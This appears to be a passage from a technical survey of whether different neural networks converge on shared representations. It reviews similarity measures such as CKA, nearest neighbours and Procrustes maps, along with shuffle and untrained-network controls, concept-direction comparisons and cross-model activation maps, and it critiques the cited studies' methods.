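In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data, objectives and modalities (such as text or images) differ. This is the best-known claim that models converge. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts are like shadows of the same world, and they expect larger models trained on more tasks to come closer to representing the world itself.

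Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models by using Wikipedia images as inputs to the vision models and the images' captions as inputs to the language models. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models, as measured by mutual nearest neighbours. The highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, but that is some 16 times the chance level of 0.0098. They leave open whether this counts as strong or weak alignment.

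Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so the chance level differed greatly between pairs. For each measure, they took the highest score over all layer pairs and correlated it with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

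| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Much of the apparent convergence in CKA therefore came from better language models being wider and deeper. Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, which suggests that both width and layer search contributed. Neighbour overlap was almost unaffected.

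Gröger and colleagues say that the trend in CKA disappears. That describes debiased CKA better than linear CKA, where a weaker correlation of 0.45 remains. All of these correlations are less certain than 204 pairs might suggest, because the pairs include only 12 language models from three families.

The trend weakened, but all 204 pairs still scored higher than the shuffled pairs at the 5% level, with both CKA and nearest neighbours. The reanalysis also leaves the original paper's main evidence intact, since Huh and colleagues had found only a very weak trend with CKA and chose nearest neighbours for that reason.

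Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other. They found no comparable agreement on how close those inputs are. When they gave CKA a kernel so narrow that only very close inputs counted, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about 0.

### Which inputs are neighbours, and how far apart they are

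In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues objected that comparing CKA with nearest neighbours changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and uses only the identities of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the trend survived in one measure and not the other.

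They therefore built a global measure that compares only which inputs are linked and ignores the lengths of the links. For each representation, a minimum spanning tree joins all the inputs into one network with the shortest possible total link length. A tree of 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that the trees of two representations have in common. On the same 204 pairs, calibrated tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968).

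You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. But a minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour (barring ties), and at most two inputs can share such a link, so at least half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours. This could explain much of the agreement between the two measures. You et al. acknowledge that links may be short and use "global" only to mean that the tree connects every input. A measure restricted to the links between distant groups would be a stronger test.

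They also tested a score that takes distances into account. Each shared link counted in full if its length, on a common scale, was the same in both representations, and counted less the more the lengths differed.

| A link keeps about 37% of its weight if its lengths differ by | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2.7 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 10% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
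| 1% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule must lower the scores, so the decline is expected. The trend with capability also flattened for both measures, which is more informative. More capable models agreed more on which inputs belong together, but this was much less clear for exact distances. The pattern was the same in 143 pairs of video and language models.

### What beating the shuffle leaves open

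Shuffling breaks every connection between the two models' activations for a text. A score above the threshold therefore shows that the models have something in common on these texts, but it may be trivial. Two language models given the same text receive the same words in the same order, so both may separate long texts from short ones, common words from rare ones, or one sentence template from another. This is less of a problem in comparisons between images and captions, because the vision model never receives the words.

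Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 texts from ten templates, and two models encode only which template each text uses. The models' CKA can be close to 1, while the scores after shuffling the texts are about 0.01. The result is highly significant, but it provides no information about the concepts the texts were meant to test.

One solution is to shuffle only among texts with the same template. In this example, every text from a template has the same activation, so shuffling doesn't change the score, and the real score no longer exceeds the threshold. If the models' activations also varied in similar ways within each template, the real score would still be higher than the shuffled ones. The same approach works for word frequency or text length if the researcher groups texts with similar values.

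No such control can rule out every alternative explanation for a high score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance can't determine what a representation is about. In English, for example, most plural nouns end in *s*. Two models' representations of "The boy" and "The boys" could match perfectly because both models represent number or because both represent the final letter. More shuffling would not distinguish these explanations, but testing irregular plurals such as "children" would help.

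Shuffling also assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the models were unrelated, every pairing of the texts would be equally probable. This assumption fails when texts come in groups. For example, if a sample has ten sentences from each of 100 articles, the 1,000 sentences are not independent, because sentences from the same article resemble each other. Shuffling them individually makes the chance scores vary too little, so an accidental match between articles can look significant. The researcher should instead shuffle whole articles, keeping each article's sentences together. A comparison that uses every token has the same problem, since tokens from one text share a context.

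Shuffling whole articles tests whether the models are related at all, while allowing for the dependence between sentences within the same article. Shuffling sentences within each article tests whether their similarity reflects anything beyond which article a sentence came from.

### Untrained networks and input similarity

Even a network with random weights tends to give similar inputs similar activations. Two untrained networks can therefore score above a shuffled baseline because they received the same inputs. Comparing the scores of trained networks with those of untrained ones tests whether a score reflects anything the models learned.

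*Convergence Without Understanding* compared trained and untrained versions of 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The untrained versions were more similar to one another than the trained ones were. Mean CKA was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones, and overlap in five nearest neighbours was 0.592 and 0.435, respectively.

The CKA figures are hard to interpret because the study used ordinary CKA. White noise of width 4,096 would score 0.84 on 800 inputs, so untrained activations may score higher because their variance is more even. The neighbour scores don't have this problem, and their chance level is 5/799, or 0.006. The inputs were 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. If the models had matched only in grouping problems by benchmark, the overlap would have been about 0.025, so the untrained models' overlap must also reflect finer details, such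 as prompt length or particular words.

The study concludes that training drives models apart from a similar starting point. That is possible, but training may instead replace similarities inherited from the input with learned ones, in which case total similarity could fall even as the learned part grew. An overlap of 0.435 is therefore not evidence of shared learning by itself, and the higher score for untrained models doesn't show that shared learning is absent. Comparing a trained model with an untrained version of the other model would help, because that pair should lack any similarity that requires both models to be trained.

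Gröger and colleagues, by contrast, found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when they fed the same inputs to unrelated random networks in a simulation. Their inputs were random vectors with many dimensions, which are all about equally far apart, so the networks probably had little structure to pass on, whereas real prompts have much more.

Another approach is to remove the similarity of the inputs before comparing the models. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, start with a similarity table $K_0$ for the raw inputs, such as the pixels of images. They find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits each model's own table, subtract it, and compute CKA from the remainders:

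$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0 .$$

(The remainder may not be a valid similarity table, so they also remove its negative eigenvalues.)

In the main illustration, the first layers of two image classifiers with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, while those of a trained classifier and a copy trained further on other images had a CKA of 0.95. After the correction, the trained pair scored higher than the random pair, as one would expect, at 0.72 compared with 0.43. The illustration used just 20 images, so width may have inflated the original scores too.

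In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used 50 random networks to set the threshold. They then counted how many of 50 classifiers trained on one set of images resembled a classifier trained on another set more than the random networks resembled each other. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA identified all 50. Ordinary CKA identified either none or 14, depending on how the researchers had randomised the weights. In the last four blocks, neither version identified more than two.

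Text has no direct equivalent of pixels, so a researcher comparing language models has to choose what $K_0$ measures. For example, $K_0$ could be the number of tokens two texts share, or whether they use the same template. The correction removes only effects proportional to $K_0$, so it may leave some confounding. It may also remove too much, because texts that share words often share meaning. If the score stays high after the correction, shared words are a less likely explanation for it. A drop could mean that the original score reflected only shared words, or that the correction also removed similarity due to meaning.

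## Agreement between models on the relations among concepts

A high similarity score on varied texts gives little information about how two models represent a particular concept. To compare concepts more directly, researchers can give both models sentences that differ in a single word, or compare the relations among many concept directions in one model with those in the other. Studies of both kinds find that language models agree substantially on how concepts relate. But two models can agree overall and still place or use a particular concept differently.

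### Comparing concepts without shared coordinates

Hu and colleagues put many words into the same sentence frame, so the frame can't create differences between the rows of a model's activation matrix. The words still differ in length and frequency as well as meaning, so this approach needs controls.

The other approach starts from concept directions. The cosine between two directions in the same model doesn't change when we rotate that model's activations. Suppose that in one model honesty and kindness have a cosine of 0.6, honesty and caution 0.3, and kindness and caution 0.1. We can compare these with the same three cosines in a second model, even if its width is different. If every cosine matched exactly, a single rotation would carry all of one model's unit-length directions onto the other's, after padding the narrower model's vectors with zeros.

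Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, made such tables for 1,036 concepts in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, language models wrote 1,000 stories that expressed it and 1,000 that expressed its opposite, such as admitting an error and hiding one. The concept's direction was the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of stories. The researchers ranked each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 within each model, then correlated the ranks between models. The median correlation was 0.987, and a tenth of concepts fell below 0.967. They checked concepts one at a time because a single correlation over the full table could hide disagreement about one concept, which accounts for only 0.2% of the pairs.

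Rank correlations don't measure the size of the cosines, but the sizes were also similar across models. Among 29 concepts about cooperation and compromise, the mean cosine was 0.76 in Qwen, 0.71 in Llama and 0.74 in Gemma.

All three models processed the same stories, though, and the stories differ in vocabulary. For the median concept, a score based only on word counts ranked a story expressing the concept above one expressing its opposite 98.6% of the time. Two models that tracked only vocabulary might therefore produce similar tables. Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words for each of ten concepts, and eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the originals. So a few words are unlikely to explain most of the directions, but the test left the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. A table of cosines computed from word counts would be a useful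 baseline.

Many of the pairs also contrast something desirable with something undesirable. In Qwen, the average concept vector had a cosine of about 0.3 with a direction that separates good product reviews from bad ones. A shared good-bad axis could explain part of the agreement, and removing it before comparing the tables would show how much. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that any one of the three models can be used in place of the others for broad questions about which concepts are close. That is reasonable for these stories, but it may not hold if the models are given different ones.

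A comparison between languages suggests that using the same words affects how closely the relations among concepts agree. *Where meanings converge and diverge* (2026) examined 196 concepts in 81 languages inside two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. Within each model, the relations among translated words varied greatly from language to language, with average dissimilarities of 0.91 and 0.93 (identical relations would give 0).

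### The same sentences in 23 models

Hu and colleagues applied the sentence-frame approach to 23 base models from six families, using about 300 words and six frames. One frame is neutral and only names the concept. The other five prompt the model to think of the concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. In a separate comparison, they examined how each model arranged 100 Wikipedia passages containing the same word, for each of 40 words.

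Both comparisons used debiased CKA with Gröger and colleagues' calibration. Between layers at the same relative depth, CKA stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models in both comparisons, with a modest drop near the final layers.

In one control, the researchers pooled the words of all six frames and put them back in random positions. Agreement between models fell substantially, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. They also compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Agreement with these methods was much lower than agreement between language models.

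Hu and colleagues conclude that the models share more than surface statistics. The scrambled frames contain the same concept words, so word identity alone can't explain the full agreement. But the controls don't prove that shared meaning explains the rest. Scrambled text is rare in training data, so models may differ more in how they process it. The models may also share word statistics that Word2Vec and GloVe don't capture.

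### How context moves a concept

Hu and colleagues also asked whether a frame affects a concept similarly in different models. For each of about 1,000 words, they subtracted the word's activation in the neutral frame from its activation in another frame. If every word's activation moved by the same amount in the same direction, a single steering vector would fully describe the frame's effect.

They argue that no single direction dominates, because the first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in these displacements. But principal components describe variation around the average, so this figure excludes the average displacement, which is what a steering vector would copy. Their other measure, the mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction, is more informative here. It was 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees,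 while unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. The average direction accounts for 62% of a displacement's squared length at 38 degrees and 41% at 50 degrees, so one vector captures roughly half of a frame's effect on a typical word.

The rest of the movement is partly systematic. Words with many close neighbours in Word2Vec moved less than others (rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32), and concrete words such as "carpet" stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones such as "belief" (−0.21 to −0.41). Both tendencies are modest, but they appeared in all four models for which the study reports them.

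To test whether models share this pattern, Hu and colleagues used one model to predict displacements in another. They set aside a fifth of the words. For each of these words *w*, the predicted displacement in the target model was

$$\hat\phi_{\text{target}}(w)=\frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi_{\text{target}}(w_j)}{\sum_j |s_j|},$$

where the $w_j$ are the remaining words and $s_j$ is the cosine between the displacements of *w* and $w_j$ in the source model. Suppose "lake" and "road" were the only remaining words, and "river" moved like them in the source model with cosines of 0.8 and 0.2. The prediction for "river" would be 0.8 times the target's displacement for "lake" plus 0.2 times its displacement for "road". The source supplies only cosines, so the models need no common coordinates.

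With Qwen2.5-7B as the source, the method did better than chance at predicting which held-out words would move furthest in Llama3.1-8B, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B. Even with the average displacement subtracted, the predictions still pointed partly in the right direction. Shuffled cosines and random vectors both scored near zero, but these baselines are weak because words with similar meanings probably move in similar ways in any model. Repeating the test with cosines from Word2Vec would show whether the source model contributes anything beyond ordinary word similarity.

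### Agreement and capability

More capable models agreed more on these displacements. Hu and colleagues compared 16 models with Qwen2.5-32B, which had the best score in their set on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model's CKA similarity to Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with its MMLU score but at only 0.31 with its size. They also measured principal angles. These normally require shared coordinates, so they used subspaces made of patterns across the words, since every model was given the same words. With this measure, the correlations were 0.81 with MMLU and 0.67 with size. They note that they can't separate capability from the quality of the training data.

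An earlier study found a similar link using descriptions instead of words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave 67 open models descriptions of objects and asked for the matching word. For each model, they made a table of similarities among the objects. The more a model's table resembled that of LLaMA3-70B, the better the model did on other language and reasoning tasks (rank correlation 0.83).

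Models that found the right word more than 70% of the time also had tables similar to one another, while those below 50% differed from one another in various ways, so the pattern did not come only from weak models differing from one strong model. The tables also depended on the prompt. LLaMA3-70B's table after 120 worked examples had an agreement of 0.80 with its table after one example and 0.97 with its table after 24. A score of 0.8 between two models could therefore be about as high as one model's agreement with itself under a different prompt.

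### Groups of concepts in two Gemma models

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, compared the relations within particular groups of concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They paired each sparse autoencoder latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and compared how the paired latents' vectors were arranged. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one, while random pairings averaged at most 0.034. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates the pairwise distances in one model with those in the other, never exceeded 0.22.

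For the concept groups, they selected latents using lists of related words and combined pairs of groups.

| Groups combined | Layer in 2B model | Layer in 9B model | SVCCA | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion and time | 10 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Nature and people | 10 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Country and people | 10 | 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Son and colleagues call country and people a "bad" pair and suggest that models are unlikely to group them during training. They call the two pairs with high scores "reasonable".

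The researchers chose the words independently of the result. GPT-4o wrote three lists for each group, and they kept the unambiguous words found in all three, then added more specific terms from WordNet, a lexical database. However, the paper gives no criterion, apart from the scores, for calling a pair reasonable, and texts often mention countries and people together. Another table even describes emotion and time as a bad pair. The explanation for the low score therefore seems to have come after the result. The low-scoring pair also came from different layers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts.

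The high scores may only reflect that both models separate emotion latents from time latents, although several single groups also scored above 0.6 at some layers. The models are also closely related. Hu and colleagues note that Google trained both by distillation (training a model to imitate a larger one), so agreement between them is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between models from different developers.

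### What drives agreement and where it weakens

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, tested 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, on controlled changes to sentences. On 10,000 web sentences, the average RSA correlation between models was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbours in either model, and to 0.31 when they used 2,000 neighbours.

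The selection rule exaggerates this drop. A pair counts if it is close in either model, so any selected pair that is far apart in one must be close in the other. If the two models were unrelated, half the selected pairs would have a low distance rank in the first model and a random rank in the second, and the other half the reverse. The correlation would then be about −0.6 instead of 0, so a score of 0.10 is well above chance. Distances among neighbours also vary less, which lowers the correlation even with the same amount of noise.

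Wu and Khosla also tried a smooth weighting that multiplies a separate factor for each model. Unrelated models would score about 0 under this weighting, and agreement was still lower at short distances. Models therefore probably do agree more on broad arrangement than on fine distances, but the size of the gap is uncertain. This finding is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' results, which concerned how agreement on neighbours changes with capability.

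They also compared models on groups of 50 sentences that shared one property. RSA averaged 0.48 for varied sentences, 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning but different wording, and 0.33 for sentences with the same grammatical form but different content. The 0.50 average is hard to explain if shared meaning drives agreement, because when 50 sentences mean the same thing, agreement about their relative positions must come from something else, such as vocabulary, style or length.

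In another test, one model received the original sentences and the other a mixture of original and altered ones. Reversing who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", barely changed the agreement. The tested changes to clause structure and the order of sentences also had little effect. Changing negation, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18.

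Wu and Khosla suggest that the shared arrangement reflects logical interpretation. But changes such as negation also replace words, while reversing the roles keeps the same words. The effect of negation grew through the middle layers, which suggests that the different words alone don't explain it, although Wu and Khosla acknowledge that their changes may alter several properties at once.

Paraphrasing one model's sentences lowered agreement (RSA) from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling their word order lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, the models agreed almost as well on scrambled sentences as on intact ones, so sensitivity to word order develops with depth. When both models received the same lists of invented words, with neither meaning nor grammar, RSA was still 0.31. Some of the agreement on normal sentences may therefore come from length, spelling or the way the models split words into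 tokens.

### Translation and concept consistency

Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish several claims that researchers often call concept alignment. Their framework assumes that each model has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of concept strengths, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation. Translation means that decoding model 1's list with model 2's decoder gives model 2's activation for the same input. Concept consistency means that both encoders give the same list for the same input.

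Each property can hold instance-wise, for every input, or only distributionally, meaning that the collection of outputs matches as a whole. In the earlier example, model A's first coordinate is 1 for "The boy" and "The teacher" and 5 for their plurals. A map that swaps 1 and 5 leaves the set of four activations unchanged, so the distributions match exactly, but each singular phrase now has the value for plurals.

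Translation can also hold without concept consistency. Suppose each model's dictionary has two identical entries for plural. If one encoder always uses entry 1 and the other always uses entry 2, either decoder can decode either list correctly, even though the lists never match. Conversely, identical lists guarantee translation if each decoder reconstructs its own model's activations perfectly. Real autoencoders reconstruct them only approximately, so the guarantee can fail.

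Dhimoila and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with different objectives on Llama and Gemma models. They tested translation and consistency separately, partly by checking whether probes and interventions carried over.

| Training objective, besides reconstruction | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Translation | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Consistency | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Both, instance-wise | 0.73 | 0.70 |
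| Both, distributional only | 0.08 | 0 |
| Both, distributional plus 1% paired data | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Training for one property did not reliably produce the other. Matching distributions alone failed almost completely, but pairing 1% of the data was enough to solve the problem. These results show the effects of the training objectives and don't establish how similar the models would be without such training.

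The distinction also matters for crosscoders. In tests on vision models, their consistency was 0.79 when all encoders contributed to one shared list but 0 when each encoder was used alone.

### Same relations, different placement and use

*Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) found that the overall relations among concepts were similar across models, but that where concepts fell along particular contrasts differed. The experiment used 40 small models with the same design, some trained only on English and others on English plus one of eight other languages. For each pair of models, the researchers rotated one model's activations to match the other's on 3,000 common words (the next section explains such maps). They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, for example where "wedding dress" fell between red and white.

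Bilingual models differed from English-only models in these positions by more than English-only models trained from different random seeds differed from each other. This remained true when the bilingual and English-only models had seen the same amount of English. The table shows the average excess over differences between seeds, with its standard deviation across 16 comparisons.

| What the researchers compared | Excess difference | Standard deviation |
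|---|---|---|
| 25 nearest neighbours | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Cosines between concepts | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Positions along contrasts | 0.386 | 0.248 |

The rows use different units, so 0.386 doesn't mean that positions differed nine times as much as cosines. The excess was about 1.6 standard deviations for positions and about 1 for the other measures. This is moderate evidence that positions changed more consistently than overall relations did.

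The position of "wedding dress" between red and white is a relation among three concepts, so two models that agreed exactly on every relation would agree on this one too. But an average over hundreds of thousands of relations can be high even if the models disagree on this one. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that a particular concept occupies the same place in both models. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the differences affected what the models wrote.

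Even if models agreed perfectly on the relations among concepts, they could still use a concept differently, as with models A and D. Scherbakov and colleagues applied each model's output weights directly to its concept vectors to see which tokens the vectors would favour. Although the three models related the concepts in nearly the same way, they favoured tokens from different mixes of writing systems. This method skips the remaining layers, so it gives only a rough idea of a vector's effect on the output.

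Steering provides more direct evidence, and its results were more alike across models. In all three families, adding concept vectors to a model made its responses express the intended concepts, with average scores between 1.18 and 1.27 out of 2 at the best settings. Each model received its own vectors, so the similar scores don't show that a vector from one model would work in another.

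## Learned maps from one model's activations to another's

When two models have unrelated coordinates, a researcher can fit a map between them on paired inputs and test whether a probe or concept direction from one model works in the other after mapping. Such maps work well for many pairs of models. What researchers can infer about the models from a success depends on how flexible the map was and whether the test used texts and concepts left out of the fitting.

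### Rotations and affine maps

Let *X* and *Y* hold two models' activations for the same *n* texts, with the column means subtracted. The Procrustes map is the rotation or reflection *W* that minimises

$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(W^\top X^\top Y).$$

Only the last term depends on *W*, because a rotation leaves the length of *X* unchanged. Write the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The trace then equals $\mathrm{tr}(Z\Sigma)$ with $Z=V^\top W^\top U$. Since *Z* is also a rotation or reflection, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when *Z* is the identity. That gives

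$$W=UV^\top .$$

To map a new activation, one subtracts the first model's mean, multiplies by *W* and adds the second model's mean.

For models A and B from the earlier example, $X^\top Y$ has just two nonzero entries, 16 in row 1, column 2 and 9 in row 2, column 3. The solution correctly maps the first axis to the second and the second to the third. The third axis can map to either the positive or the negative direction of the first, because the four phrases don't vary along the third axis. Real data can also leave part of the rotation undetermined. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) fitted rotations on 750 texts in models with at least 3,072 dimensions, too few texts to determine the rotation in every direction. The undetermined directions made up at most 1.7% of a new activation, and choosing a different solution for them barely changed the results.

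An affine map drops the constraint on *W*. The least-squares solution is

$$W=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,\qquad b=\bar y-\bar x W,$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the two means and *b* is the constant shift. The ridge penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without it, the inverse doesn't exist when there are fewer texts than dimensions.

An affine map from model A to model C, the stretched copy of A, fits perfectly. But the best rotation doesn't change A's activations at all, and it leaves 80% of C's squared length unexplained.

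### Why a rotation is stronger evidence

Each column of an affine *W* is a linear regression that predicts one coordinate of the second model's activations from all the coordinates of the first's, so the whole map is equivalent to thousands of linear probes. If it predicts new activations well, weighted sums of the first model's activations can recover the second model's information, but the two models may arrange that information very differently. Suppose the plural direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first model and 1 in the second. An affine map can multiply that direction by 100, which turns a weak grammatical-number signal into one of the most prominent directions.

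A flexible map can also assemble a direction that the first model doesn't have. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) also tested a rotation, because a flexible map could build the second model's refusal direction out of whatever correlates with it in the first.

A rotation preserves every angle and length. If a rotation from one model's activations to another's fits new texts closely, the two models arrange those texts in nearly the same way. Some rotation will carry any single direction onto any other, so Bosco and Srinivasan's claim that a rotation has no freedom to synthesise a direction is true only of the arrangement as a whole. The constraint matters only when many directions have to move together, which makes a rotation tested on one concept weaker evidence than one tested on fifty.

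The fit of a learned rotation, like CKA, depends mostly on high-variance directions, so a rotation can align two models' activations well overall and still map a low-variance concept to the wrong direction.

### Overfitting and how to control for it

A map between two models of width 4,096 has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. As in the argument against CCA, if 1,000 texts have linearly independent activations in the first model, such a map can fit any targets exactly, even random numbers.

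Rotations are less flexible, but they overfit too. A rotation can fit exactly only if the dot products between texts are the same in both sets of activations. Random vectors in high dimensions come close to this, because they have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular. For 1,024 texts and two models whose activations are random noise with 4,096 dimensions, the best rotation removes about 94% of the squared distance between the two sets. With either kind of map, a close fit on the training texts is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

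Testing on held-out texts reveals this if those texts are not close variants of the ones used to fit the map. If the texts come from templates, some templates should be kept out of the fitting entirely.

The data used to fit the map also needs to exclude the concept under test, as in the test for re-encoding between layers. When a researcher fits a map on singular and plural phrases, the pairing effectively labels which of the second model's activations are plural. The map can then line up the two class means even if the models share nothing else.

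The third control is to fit the map again after shuffling which texts are paired, then test it on correctly paired ones. Bosco and Srinivasan did this with a rotation from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that passes information between tokens by updating a running state. They trained a probe for harmful requests on the first model and used it on the second. Its score was AUROC, the percentage of harmful-harmless pairs in which the probe gives the harmful request the higher score, so guessing gives 50. The probe scored 100 when the rotation was fitted to correctly paired texts and 33 when it was fitted to shuffled ones.

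A score of 33 is well below guessing, which suggests that the result of any one shuffle is partly luck. A few hundred shuffles would give a proper chance level. The paired prompts were also harmful and harmless requests, so the correct pairing carried information about the concept under test into the rotation. A stricter control would shuffle harmful requests only with other harmful requests, and harmless ones only with other harmless ones. If the probe still transferred, the rotation would have needed only the two class means.

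Ahmad and colleagues compared both kinds of map on the same data. They worked within single models, where no change of coordinates should be necessary, and mapped activations for claims in other languages onto those for the same claims in English. Llama-3B judged Arabic claims almost at random, with an AUROC of 52.3, although a probe on its activations reached 87.1. Applying a rotation and a shift while the model ran raised the AUROC of its own judgments to 84.1. An unconstrained map fitted on the same pairs gave worse results than no intervention. Overfitting is a likely reason, since there were only 750 pairs and the activations had thousands of dimensions.

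### Matching the layers

A map also needs a rule for which layers to connect. The most common rule uses relative depth. If the source model has $L_s$ layers and the target $L_t$, target layer $\ell_t$ takes its input from source layer

$$\ell_s=\left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\,\ell_t\right\rfloor .$$

One rule pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 20 of a 32-layer model with layer 10 of a 16-layer one. Another pairs layers that are the same number of layers from the output. Other rules combine several source layers for each target layer, weighting them by CKA or by optimal transport, which matches one set of features to another with the least total mismatch.

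Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues learned the weights instead in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026). Their network uses the source activations for a prompt to set how much each source layer contributes to each target layer. A single feature map, shared by all layers, then converts the mixture into the target's coordinates. They trained it on about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives top-1 retrieval scores on new prompts for models of comparable size. All four rows use the same kind of feature map.

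| Layer rule | Source layers per target layer | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | One | 0.727 |
| Counting back from the output | One | 0.716 |
| Weighted by CKA | Several | 0.544 |
| Learned weights | Several | 0.833 |

CKA did worst, which fits the earlier finding that a few very large activations can make it nearly useless for matching layers. The learned weights mostly followed depth, with the weights for each target layer concentrated on a band of neighbouring source layers. Neighbouring layers share most of their content through the residual stream, so combining them may simply reduce noise. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the target's computation is spread over the band.

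Relative depth scored 0.541 when each pair of layers had its own linear regression, as in the earlier method Command-V. Each regression had to learn a full map from about 1,000 conversations, while the shared map could learn from all layers at once. The shared map also has a nonlinear part, so overfitting by the regressions may not explain the whole gap.

If a researcher searches for the best pair of layers, the shuffled analysis should repeat the search, as with CKA.

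### Models that never saw each other's language

Two English models may produce similar activations because they process the same words. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, removed most of this effect by comparing models trained on one language each. The models came from the Goldfish family, which uses one design but separate training texts and vocabularies for each language. For all 36 pairs of nine languages, they fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 more.

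They tested retrieval by mapping a sentence's activation into the other model and checking whether the nearest activation there, by cosine similarity, belonged to the sentence's translation. Guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. They also tried a small neural network as a map.

| Map | Correct retrievals | With training sentences as extra candidates | Squared error | CKA after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
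| None | 0.2% | 0% | 2.258 | 0.713 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Affine | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.439 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.456 | 0.760 |

These results are for the final layer. Middle layers did better, with 98.1% for English to French at layer 8. Overfitting can't explain scores this high on new sentences. Rotation doesn't change CKA, so CKA could not have shown that the raw coordinates were useless for retrieval.

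The affine map had the lower reconstruction error but retrieved fewer sentences. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it distorts angles, which the retrieval test depends on. Least squares shrinks whatever it can't predict well towards the average, which may include some of the detail that distinguishes one sentence from another. Reconstruction error and retrieval can rank maps in opposite orders, so a study that reports only one of them may mislead readers about which map is better.

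Translation preserves names, numbers and sentence length, which probably help identify many sentences. The retrieval score is strong evidence that the models arrange whole sentences similarly, but weaker evidence about any one concept, because two sentences usually differ in many ways at once.

### Anchor coordinates

Another approach avoids fitting a map altogether. Choose *k* reference inputs, called anchors, and describe each activation by how similar it is to the activation of each anchor in the same model:

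$$r(x)=\big[s(h(x),h(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(h(x),h(a_k))\big].$$

Here *s* can be the cosine or the angle. The *k* coordinates then have the same meaning in every model, whatever its width. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, credit the idea to Moschella and colleagues.

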